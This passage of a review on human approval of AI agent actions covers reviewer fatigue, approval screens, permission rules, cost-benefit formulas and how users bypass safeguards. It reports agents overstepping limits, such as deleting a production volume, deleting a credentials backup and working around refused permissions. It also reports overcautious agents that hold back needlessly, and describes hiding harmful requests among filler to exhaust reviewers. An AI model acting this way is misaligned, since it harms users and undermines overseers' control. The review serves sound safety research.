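*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about approving seven types of agent action, including infrastructure changes and destructive commands. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, so careful code review did not reliably carry over to approving actions.

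Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Warning a team about the PocketOS accident therefore probably won't fix its approvals. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible.

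Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan describes all of the work while the user is still thinking about the task. A request to approve a shell command interrupts the user partway through the work, when they may be thinking about something else.

But people reject plans for reasons other than danger. They may prefer another approach, and changing course takes little effort before the work starts. The 39% is therefore weak evidence that people spot dangers in plans, and better evidence that they check whether the agent is doing the right job. In the survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

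An engineer who has just reported a failing disk in node 3 would have a good chance of noticing if a plan began with node 1 instead. Approving a plan protects less against decisions the agent makes later. The PocketOS agent found its token halfway through a routine job, so a plan written at the start could not have included it.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an engineer approves draining node 1 because the agent asked for it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. For example, an engineer might approve draining node 3 without learning that node 1 is already down, because the request did not mention it.

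Reviewers are more tempted to make both errors when the agent is reliable. If the last 200 requests were harmless, reading the next one carefully takes effort and will almost certainly not change the decision. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the same difficulty among pilots. People cannot spend hours watching effectively for rare, unpredictable events, and operators of highly reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. An agent that makes fewer mistakes may still be safer overall, but its reviewer is more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

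Reviews of code written by agents show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

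Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly. If the agents improved, some of the extra approvals were justified, and some of the drop in scrutiny may have been justified too.

Designs such as Podala Narasimha's rely on pull requests as the safer route for deletions in live systems. But *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that, in the projects it studied, between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' pull requests that changed both an application and its deployment infrastructure were merged in under 31 minutes with no visible review. A team that relies on pull requests has to make sure someone reads them.

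Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but when the checks passed they often missed it and still felt highly confident. An approval request resembles the case where checks pass, because nothing has failed yet. The reviewer of a dangerous drain sees a normal command on a working cluster, unless a dry run or a health check reveals the problem.

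### Showing the consequence of an action

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information leads to better decisions. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals but nothing more detailed. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier copying.

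The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Every participant answered 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The first version, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third added the user's original restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the full log but showed how they were connected. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment came from raw rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the steps behind this statement and left the reviewer to decide whether the restriction allowed the action.

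| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, stated as a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts, and the added benefit of connecting those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The better screens also led people to refuse slightly more harmless requests. The saving of about five seconds per decision compared with the full log is somewhat more certain, since its interval just excludes zero.

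The consequence statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress these cases too much and that a diagram or step-by-step derivation might work better.

The study used email, documents and purchasing instead of infrastructure, and the analysis was exploratory. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than an engineer whose agent is nearly always right. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best approval screen, and the rate is probably higher for routine approvals at work.

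In a separate test, the researchers gave the same evidence to software instead of a reviewer. The software blocked an action whenever the evidence showed a violation or was incomplete. One agent carried out unsafe actions in 52 of 120 malicious runs without the software and in 6 with it, while the number of harmless runs it completed fell from 104 to 100. The agents used small models, and the software had a complete record of their actions, which a real company may lack. With only partial records, the software blocked many more harmless runs. Even so, the result supports AWS's advice to filter out forbidden requests before a person sees them.

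### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

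Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. The data fit that account, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The product required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting their settings. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous.

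Interrupting works best when harm builds up slowly. An engineer watching an agent shut down 50 idle servers one by one could stop it after the second mistake. No one could realistically have intervened when a single request deleted the PocketOS volume. Watching also takes attention, and the longest turns in Anthropic's data lasted more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, but the evidence on fatigue supports it. The argument is much weaker against requiring approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo. In the same research, a model classified only 0.8% of tool calls on Anthropic's public interface as apparently irreversible.

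### What to show, and how seldom to ask

A reviewer needs to see the engineer's original instruction next to the exact action and target. Trusted software, not the agent, should supply these facts and the current state of the system. The screen should show what the action would change, link to the evidence, and clearly mark anything the software could not establish. The command alone is not enough. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

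For draining node 3, the screen might show that the service would keep two working copies but have no spare until about 11:00. It could also include a question about whether anything before 11:00 makes that unacceptable, which would give the engineer a reason to mention the customer demonstration at 9:00.

AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning in an approval request, but this could make engineers less likely to catch a mistake. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but help when they make its answer easy to check. Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Before an irreversible step such as erasing the old disk, the approval screen could ask the engineer which node the old disk came from before showing which disk the agent has chosen. This would be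 tedious for every restart, so it should be reserved for the most dangerous actions.

No experiment has established how many approvals a person can handle well. Fifty in a session is clearly too many for plain prompts, given the 5% detection rate in Anthropic's study. Reading time also sets a rough limit. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours, while ten would take under six minutes. A handful per shift is a sensible starting point for production work, though this is a judgement rather than a measured threshold.

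Asking less often helps most if the remaining requests are ones a reviewer might refuse. Suppose again that 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and that fixed limits, automatic checks and standing approvals handle 990 of them without asking an engineer. If both harmful requests are among the ten that reach the engineer, the engineer should refuse one in five instead of one in 500. But if the earlier controls approve the harmful requests as routine, the engineer will have no chance to refuse them.

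When harmful requests are rare even among those ten, planting some as tests can help keep reviewers alert. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, people searching for rare letters found more of them when test targets were mixed in, but the benefit depended on the tests resembling the real targets. Reviewers tested only with deletions may not get better at spotting a request to drain the wrong node.

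The planted requests would also show whether approval is working as a control. If engineers regularly approve them, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its official tier allows, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out. The team should then redesign the screen, cut the number of requests or take the action away from the agent.

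## Can the limits be set before the work begins?

A fixed limit can replace an approval request only if someone sets the limit before the agent needs it. For example, someone has to fill in KAIJU's list of permitted tools before the agent starts. Advocates of fixed limits think this is realistic because most operational work is repetitive. Critics reply that nobody can list in advance the permissions needed to fix an unexpected fault, and that even routine requests are often too vague to turn into a list. "Clean up old branches" doesn't define "old", and "cancel my job" doesn't identify the job.

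In a small example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish and one an old backup of login credentials. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup. One sentence from the user could have prevented this, but users rarely list what an agent must leave alone, and a user who had remembered the backup might have moved it first.

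Agents also seldom ask about a limit that nobody has mentioned. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 tasks, first with complete instructions and then with parts missing or unclear. With complete instructions, the agents finished the work and obeyed every restriction in 76.5% of runs. When the researchers left out the restrictions, the agents still finished 77.5% of the time but always broke at least one restriction. The test's design partly explains that result, since no agent can knowingly follow a rule it hasn't seen.

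Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if someone had answered every question the agents asked. When the goal was missing, the completion rate would have risen from 13.8% to 38.0%. When the restrictions were missing, the share of runs that obeyed them would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%. An agent may notice that a goal is missing because it gets stuck, whereas a missing restriction doesn't stop it from working.

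### People who wrote their own rules

Yan's experiment tested whether users can set sensible limits in advance. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

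One group approved or refused every action. In the automated-review group, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. The remaining group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
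|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The automated-review result also depends on human decisions, because the model flagged every harmful action and participants then approved nearly half of them.

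The rules had little effect because most of them only required the agent to ask before acting. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's data don't identify why they approved so much. People who chose "never" for a category got no requests about it, so those who did get requests were probably more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even counting the actions that the "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreaching actions ran in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

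The private-information category shows how hard it was to choose the right rule in advance. Every action in it went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Participants could not have known this when they wrote their rules, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never". In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required.

### Whether engineers would write better rules

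Engineers have several advantages over Yan's participants. They know their services, and they can write a rule about one cluster instead of deletion in general. They can test a rule against past incidents and ask a colleague to review it. Yan's participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study and had nothing real at stake. Some of the overreach was also mild. Of the participants who approved each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would welcome that call, but few engineers would welcome a volume deletion they hadn't requested.

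But engineers also write faulty rules, such as the one in Podala Narasimha's sample that would have blocked a plain request to cordon node 3. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on controlling agents, points out that studies of enforcement assume the policy is correct. It suggests that policy-writing mistakes may cause at least as much real-world risk as enforcement failures, and finds that this research does not yet measure such mistakes.

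### Staying within permissions and still going too far

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. The agents may both have stayed within their permissions, but they did more than the users wanted. Salerno and colleagues therefore want permission systems to separate what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do.

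The survey suggests which limits a team can set in advance. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator access to a machine. A team can write rules like these without knowing the task. Deletion is harder to settle, since only 23.4% ruled it out entirely, though 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions. Two-thirds were less likely to grant any request that did not fit the task, and a rule can check that fit only against a record of the task.

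A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee who was using Codex to find a bug refused several of its requests. Eventually, the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said, though they could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete a stalled copy of a service may be objecting to that command alone or to any step that stops the copy. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

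The participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, and the study covered software development in general. It shows that these problems occur but is weak evidence of how often they would occur on live infrastructure.

### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent that reliably recognised unclear permission could make up for gaps in the rules. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar work. For each proposed action, the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The study compared each model's choices with the majority judgement of three computer science students on the same scenarios.

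Every model made mistakes in both directions. These five include the extremes:

| Model | Acted when most students would not | Held back when most students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Newer models may do better. Some of these mistakes are also differences of opinion, because the students agreed with one another only moderately.

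Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one important respect. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either moving a thumbnail to the Trash or deleting it permanently. Pochampally also wrote a simple rule that searched for risky words and phrases about missing information. Its answers matched the students' more often than those of eight of the ten models did, but they differed between the two scenarios in only 9 of 48 pairs. A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect whether an action can be undone.

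All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work than when they judged a proposed action. In a follow-up with 48 of the scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of cases when judging an action. When it had tools and a task to complete, it stopped to ask the user anything in only 4.2%. The cause is uncertain because the version with tools never mentioned permission and did not show the proposed action, but that version is closer to how an operations agent works.

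The software around the model, or harness, can also affect how often an agent asks questions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model in two harnesses. It asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. A team could therefore get more questions from an agent without changing its model, but would also have to check whether the questions were useful.

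Clear rules made a large difference. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. These policies were short and directly relevant, unlike the conflicting rules that confused Codex in Dhuri's experiment. The result is encouraging for written procedures, but it doesn't help with faults that have no written procedure.

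### Training agents to use less authority

Developers can also train a model to prefer less powerful actions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes training a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks. Software scores each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing something, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things and leaving lasting effects. It then compares the whole run with what the task needed:

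Δ(*τ*, *x*) = max(*z*(*τ*) − *z*req(*x*), 0)

Here *z*(*τ*) is the highest score the run *τ* reached on each dimension, and *z*req(*x*) is the level that task *x* requires. The software compares the two separately on each dimension, and any excess, Δ, lowers the model's reward. For example, the model loses reward for editing the file if the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, but not if the task calls for the edit. Finishing the task and correctly handing a problem to a person both raise the reward, so the model can't do well by refusing everything.

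Training reduced the share of test runs with excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79% and raised the share that completed the task safely from 64.4% to 98.5%. These figures come from the best of three training attempts, and the test tasks used the same kind of environment as the training tasks.

The improvement did not carry over to Yang and colleagues' test, in which limited tools sometimes fail temporarily. The model used broad tools unnecessarily in 45.2% of those tasks before training and 45.0% after. The researchers then trained it on 400 more tasks, half modelled on that kind of failure, and the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding an instruction to prefer limited tools lowered it to 26.7%.

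Training also requires foresight, because somebody has to decide how much authority each training task needs, and the model improved most in situations like those it had practised. The researchers recommend using this training alongside permission gates and sandboxes.

### Four ways to set limits with incomplete knowledge

The simplest method is to set limits for each type of task. An agent cleaning up branches might have no access to servers and be able to delete only branches that developers have merged. Ji and colleagues' results support setting different limits for different work. Agents went beyond the intended scope in 14.4% of runs on tickets and project boards, 59.8% on deployment and traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The last two categories involve shared settings, so a change meant for one service can affect others.

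For a familiar task, a team can find out by experiment which permissions are necessary. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method is designed to detect rules files that request too many permissions, but it could also help a team set limits. The team should include failures in the tests, because a drain that stalls may need extra permissions.

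A team can also grant temporary extensions, as Parkinson and colleagues propose. Codex and Gemini CLI already ask users to approve specific extensions, according to Wang and colleagues. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a system that issues short-lived credentials for an approved change on AWS and limits them to that change.

Granting permissions one step at a time usually doesn't leave an agent with more than it needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that in about 99% of 23,448 simulated Google workflows, this produced a set of permissions as small as one chosen by looking at the whole workflow. The person approving a new permission may still have to choose between one that allows changes and one that covers more operations. For example, to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use a permission that covers 286 operations,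 including some that make changes, or a read-only one that covers 565 operations across 27 services. The approval screen should show both options.

A pre-approved procedure sets out the steps for a known fault, the conditions for using them and the point at which the agent must stop. For a failing disk, it might let the agent drain the affected node if the service's other two copies are healthy, but require it to call an engineer if the drain takes more than ten minutes. Software could take the node's name directly from the disk alert, so the agent could not enter the wrong name. The procedure should apply to only one alert at a time, because three disk alerts at once may point to a fault in the monitoring software.

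Past approvals alone are a poor basis for such a procedure, because 33.6% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

The remaining method is to approve a plan and then enforce it. The agent investigates first, so nobody has to predict the fault, and a person reviews all the proposed steps together. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove a plan obeys written safety rules before the agent starts. The system then checks each tool call against those rules, taking into account what the agent has already done. Normally the plan is only a guide, but a strict mode permits a step only if the plan says its conditions must hold at that point.

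Ma, Li and colleagues found in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) that agents that make a new plan after a failure can drop checks that the original plan required. Software should therefore recheck those requirements against the current state before each sensitive step.

### Matching the method to the work

| Method | What the team must know beforehand | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
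| Limits for each task type | Which tools and targets that work normally involves | Frequent, varied work such as cleaning up branches | The agent can still choose the wrong permitted target |
| Pre-approved procedure | The fault, its signs and a repair that works | Routine repairs, including at night | A new fault may look like a familiar one |
| Approved and enforced plan | The goal, with the steps to follow after investigation | Planned changes, or a new fault once its cause is clear | The plan may fail partway through |
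| Temporary extension | Who can grant more access, and the maximum they can grant | The early stages of a new emergency | Someone has to decide quickly with little information |

For routine repairs, the best choice is probably a procedure approved in advance that stays within limits set for that type of task. The team can write and test it during working hours, and the agent can then use it without waking anyone. Asking a person to approve a new plan each time would add little and would encourage them to approve out of habit.

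In a new emergency, the agent should start with permission to read logs and measurements. If the situation is getting worse, an engineer can briefly extend that permission to cover one reversible step, such as diverting traffic. Approving a full repair plan at this stage would be premature, because the plan would rest on a guess about the cause. Once the cause is clear, a plan gives the engineer a better view of the whole repair than a series of extensions.

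Some limits can stay in force throughout an emergency, because ruling out an outcome takes less foresight than listing everything a repair might need. A team doesn't have to predict the next fault to decide that no agent may delete the only backup. It can also decide in advance who may grant extensions and how long they last.

Suppose node 3's drain stalls at 3 a.m. for a reason the procedure doesn't cover. The agent stops and wakes the engineer, who finds that a copy of another team's service is waiting for a storage volume to detach. The engineer gives the agent permission to detach only that volume, for ten minutes, and the drain finishes. The next day, the two teams can decide whether to add that step to the procedure.

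## When does a control cost more than it saves?

Every control takes people's time, slows repairs or blocks harmless work. Waking an engineer at 3 a.m. may prevent an outage if a drain has stalled, but it probably isn't worth doing just to get approval to restart a spare test server. A rough calculation can show whether a control prevents enough harm to justify these drawbacks.

### A simple test

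A control pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*

On the left, *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions that the control catches, and *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. Their product is the average loss prevented per action. On the right, *c* is the cost of one check, *f* is the false block rate, and *w* is the cost of blocking a harmless action. The test is an illustration created for this reference, and the values of *p* and *L* below are invented.

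The table applies it to human approval of a low-risk action, such as restarting one of several web servers, and a destructive one, such as deleting a database. The value of *d* is 13.6%, the detection rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's August experiment.

| | Low-risk action | Destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Loss if harmful (*L*) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
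| Expected loss with no control | $5 | $2,500 |
| Loss that approval prevents | $0.68 | $340 |
| Reviewer's time (*c*) | About $1 | About $1 |

Approval has a net cost of about 32 cents per low-risk action, but it is well worth its cost for the destructive action, even when the reviewer misses more than six in seven harmful requests.

The result for low-risk actions is sensitive to its assumptions. If 1 in 1,000 of these actions were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, approval would prevent $6.80 of loss. The $1 review cost is based on a 36-second review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. Clicking "approve" after five seconds would cost only 14 cents, so by this calculation even a careless review saves more than it costs.

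False blocks matter more for automatic controls, because these cost little to run. If a false block wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time, it costs about $17. With the error rates from Anthropic's March test, an automated reviewer would prevent about $4.15 of loss per low-risk action, and its false blocks would cost 7 cents per action. With the error rates from AmPermBench, where requests were vaguer, it would prevent $1.49 of loss per action, and its false blocks would cost over $5. But vague requests also lead to harmful actions more often, and the reviewer would again save more than it cost once about 1 action in 2,800 was harmful.

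Even a low false block rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a control with that rate raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful action. A person who has to check every alarm will soon expect each new one to be false.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent choosing between acting and asking. The agent should ask if its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. For the low-risk action, this threshold is $1 divided by $50,000, or 1 in 50,000, so the action needs approval because it is harmful 1 time in 10,000. But the rule assumes the reviewer always answers correctly. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harm, the threshold rises to about 1 in 6,800,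 and the same action should go ahead without approval.

An average can also obscure a loss the company could not survive. If deleting one database would end the business, almost no saving would justify a 1 in 200 chance of it, and the team should rule the deletion out instead of calculating its expected cost.

### Why prompts affect one another

In Anthropic's experiment, the detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If routine requests cause that decline, they reduce the value of approval for the destructive action from $425 to $125. Spread over 50 routine prompts, the lost $300 adds $6 to the cost of each one. Even if only one session in ten includes a destructive request, the added cost averages 60 cents per prompt. A five-second click costs another 14 cents, so each routine prompt costs 74 cents, more than the 68 cents it saves.

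*Oversight Has a Capacity* describes a simulation of reviewer fatigue. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In that version, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only 64% of all actions. The simulation assumes this decline, so the result shows what fatigue would do but isn't evidence of how quickly people tire. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so 64% is far too large a share to send for review in ordinary work.

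An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, under a cautious policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. Under a policy that sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 filler actions.

There is also an argument for reviewing more than the simple test suggests, because one unnoticed mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes this formula for the average cost of an action:

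*T*(*a*) = *c*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *c*ᵣ is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how much mistakes compound. If *β* is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c*ᵣ and nothing otherwise. If *β* is 1.5 and *h* is about 0.3 times *c*ᵣ, it is to review about a fifth of actions. The formula is conceptual and assumes that all actions are equally risky and reviewers are perfect. A team that can identify the riskiest fifth of actions would do better to review those than a random fifth.

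Controls also overlap, so *d* should count only the harm that no other control would catch. After Anthropic's automated reviewer had run, the testers would have caught only 6 more of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so human approval of the destructive action would be worth about $14 instead of $340. Similarly, a snapshot that reduces the loss from $500,000 to $20,000 lowers the value of approval from $340 to $13.60. Both values still exceed $1, but the team should calculate them before adding another prompt to a long queue.

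### Waiting during an outage

If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and the agent waits five minutes for approval, the wait adds $5,000 to *c*, far more than the $340 that approval was worth for the destructive action. With the same detection rate and loss, at least 7.4% of such actions would have to be harmful before approval paid for itself. A rate that high is quite possible during an unfamiliar outage, when the agent may be guessing at the cause, so a costly delay is not enough reason to let an agent delete things unsupervised.

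A repair is a good candidate for advance approval if the fault is familiar, software can recognise its signs, and the repair is easy to undo. An engineer might spend 20 hours writing and testing the procedure, at a cost of $2,000, and avoiding the first five-minute wait would save more than that. This is true only if the service is losing something while it waits. While node 3's failing disk still works, customers get no errors, and a five-minute delay costs almost nothing. If a second copy of the service then crashes, customers do get errors, and a procedure that lets the agent restart that copy at once becomes valuable.

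People may also review less carefully when delays do the most harm. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." An engineer handling an outage while customers wait is under similar pressure.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google treat approval of every action as a temporary stage while people learn whether the safety checks work, or as a fallback when a check fails. Software reassesses the risk before each action, because diverting traffic from a group of servers, for example, may be safe on an ordinary afternoon but dangerous during a regional peak. If the risk looks high, the software withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and refers the decision to an engineer. Engineers can also pause every action in progress with an emergency control.

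*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a design for telecom networks, where each alert has to be handled within five minutes. The design divides the work by severity, as Google does. The agent repairs faults at the two lower levels and passes those at the two higher levels to people. The wait for a person therefore falls on the incidents where each minute of delay does the most harm. That makes sense if a wrong repair is also more likely and more damaging in a serious incident, but a person who takes four minutes to answer uses most of the time allowed. A team could let the agent take one reversible first step while the engineer reads the rest of the plan.

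Many operations staff would object even to that. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) reports the views of 101 people who work in infrastructure and operations. They wanted AI to take over tedious work but insisted that people control any change to production, and they ruled out automatic rollbacks. One doubted that an agent would have enough background to make the right decision. The paper reports these preferences and doesn't measure what goes wrong, but the worry about rollbacks has some basis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if dozens of changes have gone live since the last good version, restoring it may also remove bug fixes and security patches. A procedure approved in advance should therefore switch off only the faulty feature where possible.

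### How people escape friction

A control that annoys people enough may end up protecting only those who put up with it. Claude Code users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks off, and they also write rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

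Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. It is unclear whether this means all users or only those who had written a rule, so between about 24% and 48% of all users had in effect approved everything in advance. The figures date from before Anthropic made automated review the default, and that mode suspends such rules.

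UpGuard (2026), a security company, found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub:

| Runs without approval | Share of files |
|---|---|
| "find", a search command that can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| "rm", which deletes files, with any target | 22.2% |
| "git push", which uploads code | 19.7% |
| Any Python script | 14.5% |

Only 1.1% of the files had a rule forbidding anything. Developers usually keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than most. But Claude Code also encourages permissive rules. When a user keeps approving similar actions, it offers to add a rule that, UpGuard notes, can allow a command with any arguments.

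Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report the same thing among OpenAI's own staff. A sizeable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off. Other users approved commands they did not fully understand or switched to a mode with no sandbox.

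Trębacz and colleagues also describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. An automated reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask. At $1 each, manual reviews would have cost $720. If the 7 refused actions were the only harmful ones, a person with a 13.6% detection rate would have caught about one of them. This estimate is uncertain because the reviewer may have refused some harmless actions and missed some harmful ones.

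Cursor's *Run modes* calls a similar arrangement, with an automated reviewer behind a sandbox, the safest useful setup for most people.

There appear to be no comparable counts for operations teams. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of the research, found no study devoted to how people work with an operations agent over a long period. Engineers usually can't switch off a company's controls as easily as a setting on a laptop. They are more likely to get around the controls by using a role with excessive permissions or by asking a colleague who approves everything, and neither would appear in a settings file.

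When people bypass a gate, *d* falls for the whole company. If a gate catches 13.6% of harm in the sessions that use it, but a quarter of sessions bypass it, it catches about 10% of harm overall, assuming all sessions are equally risky. The bypassed sessions may be riskier, because people who switch off the checks may also give the agent longer and harder tasks.

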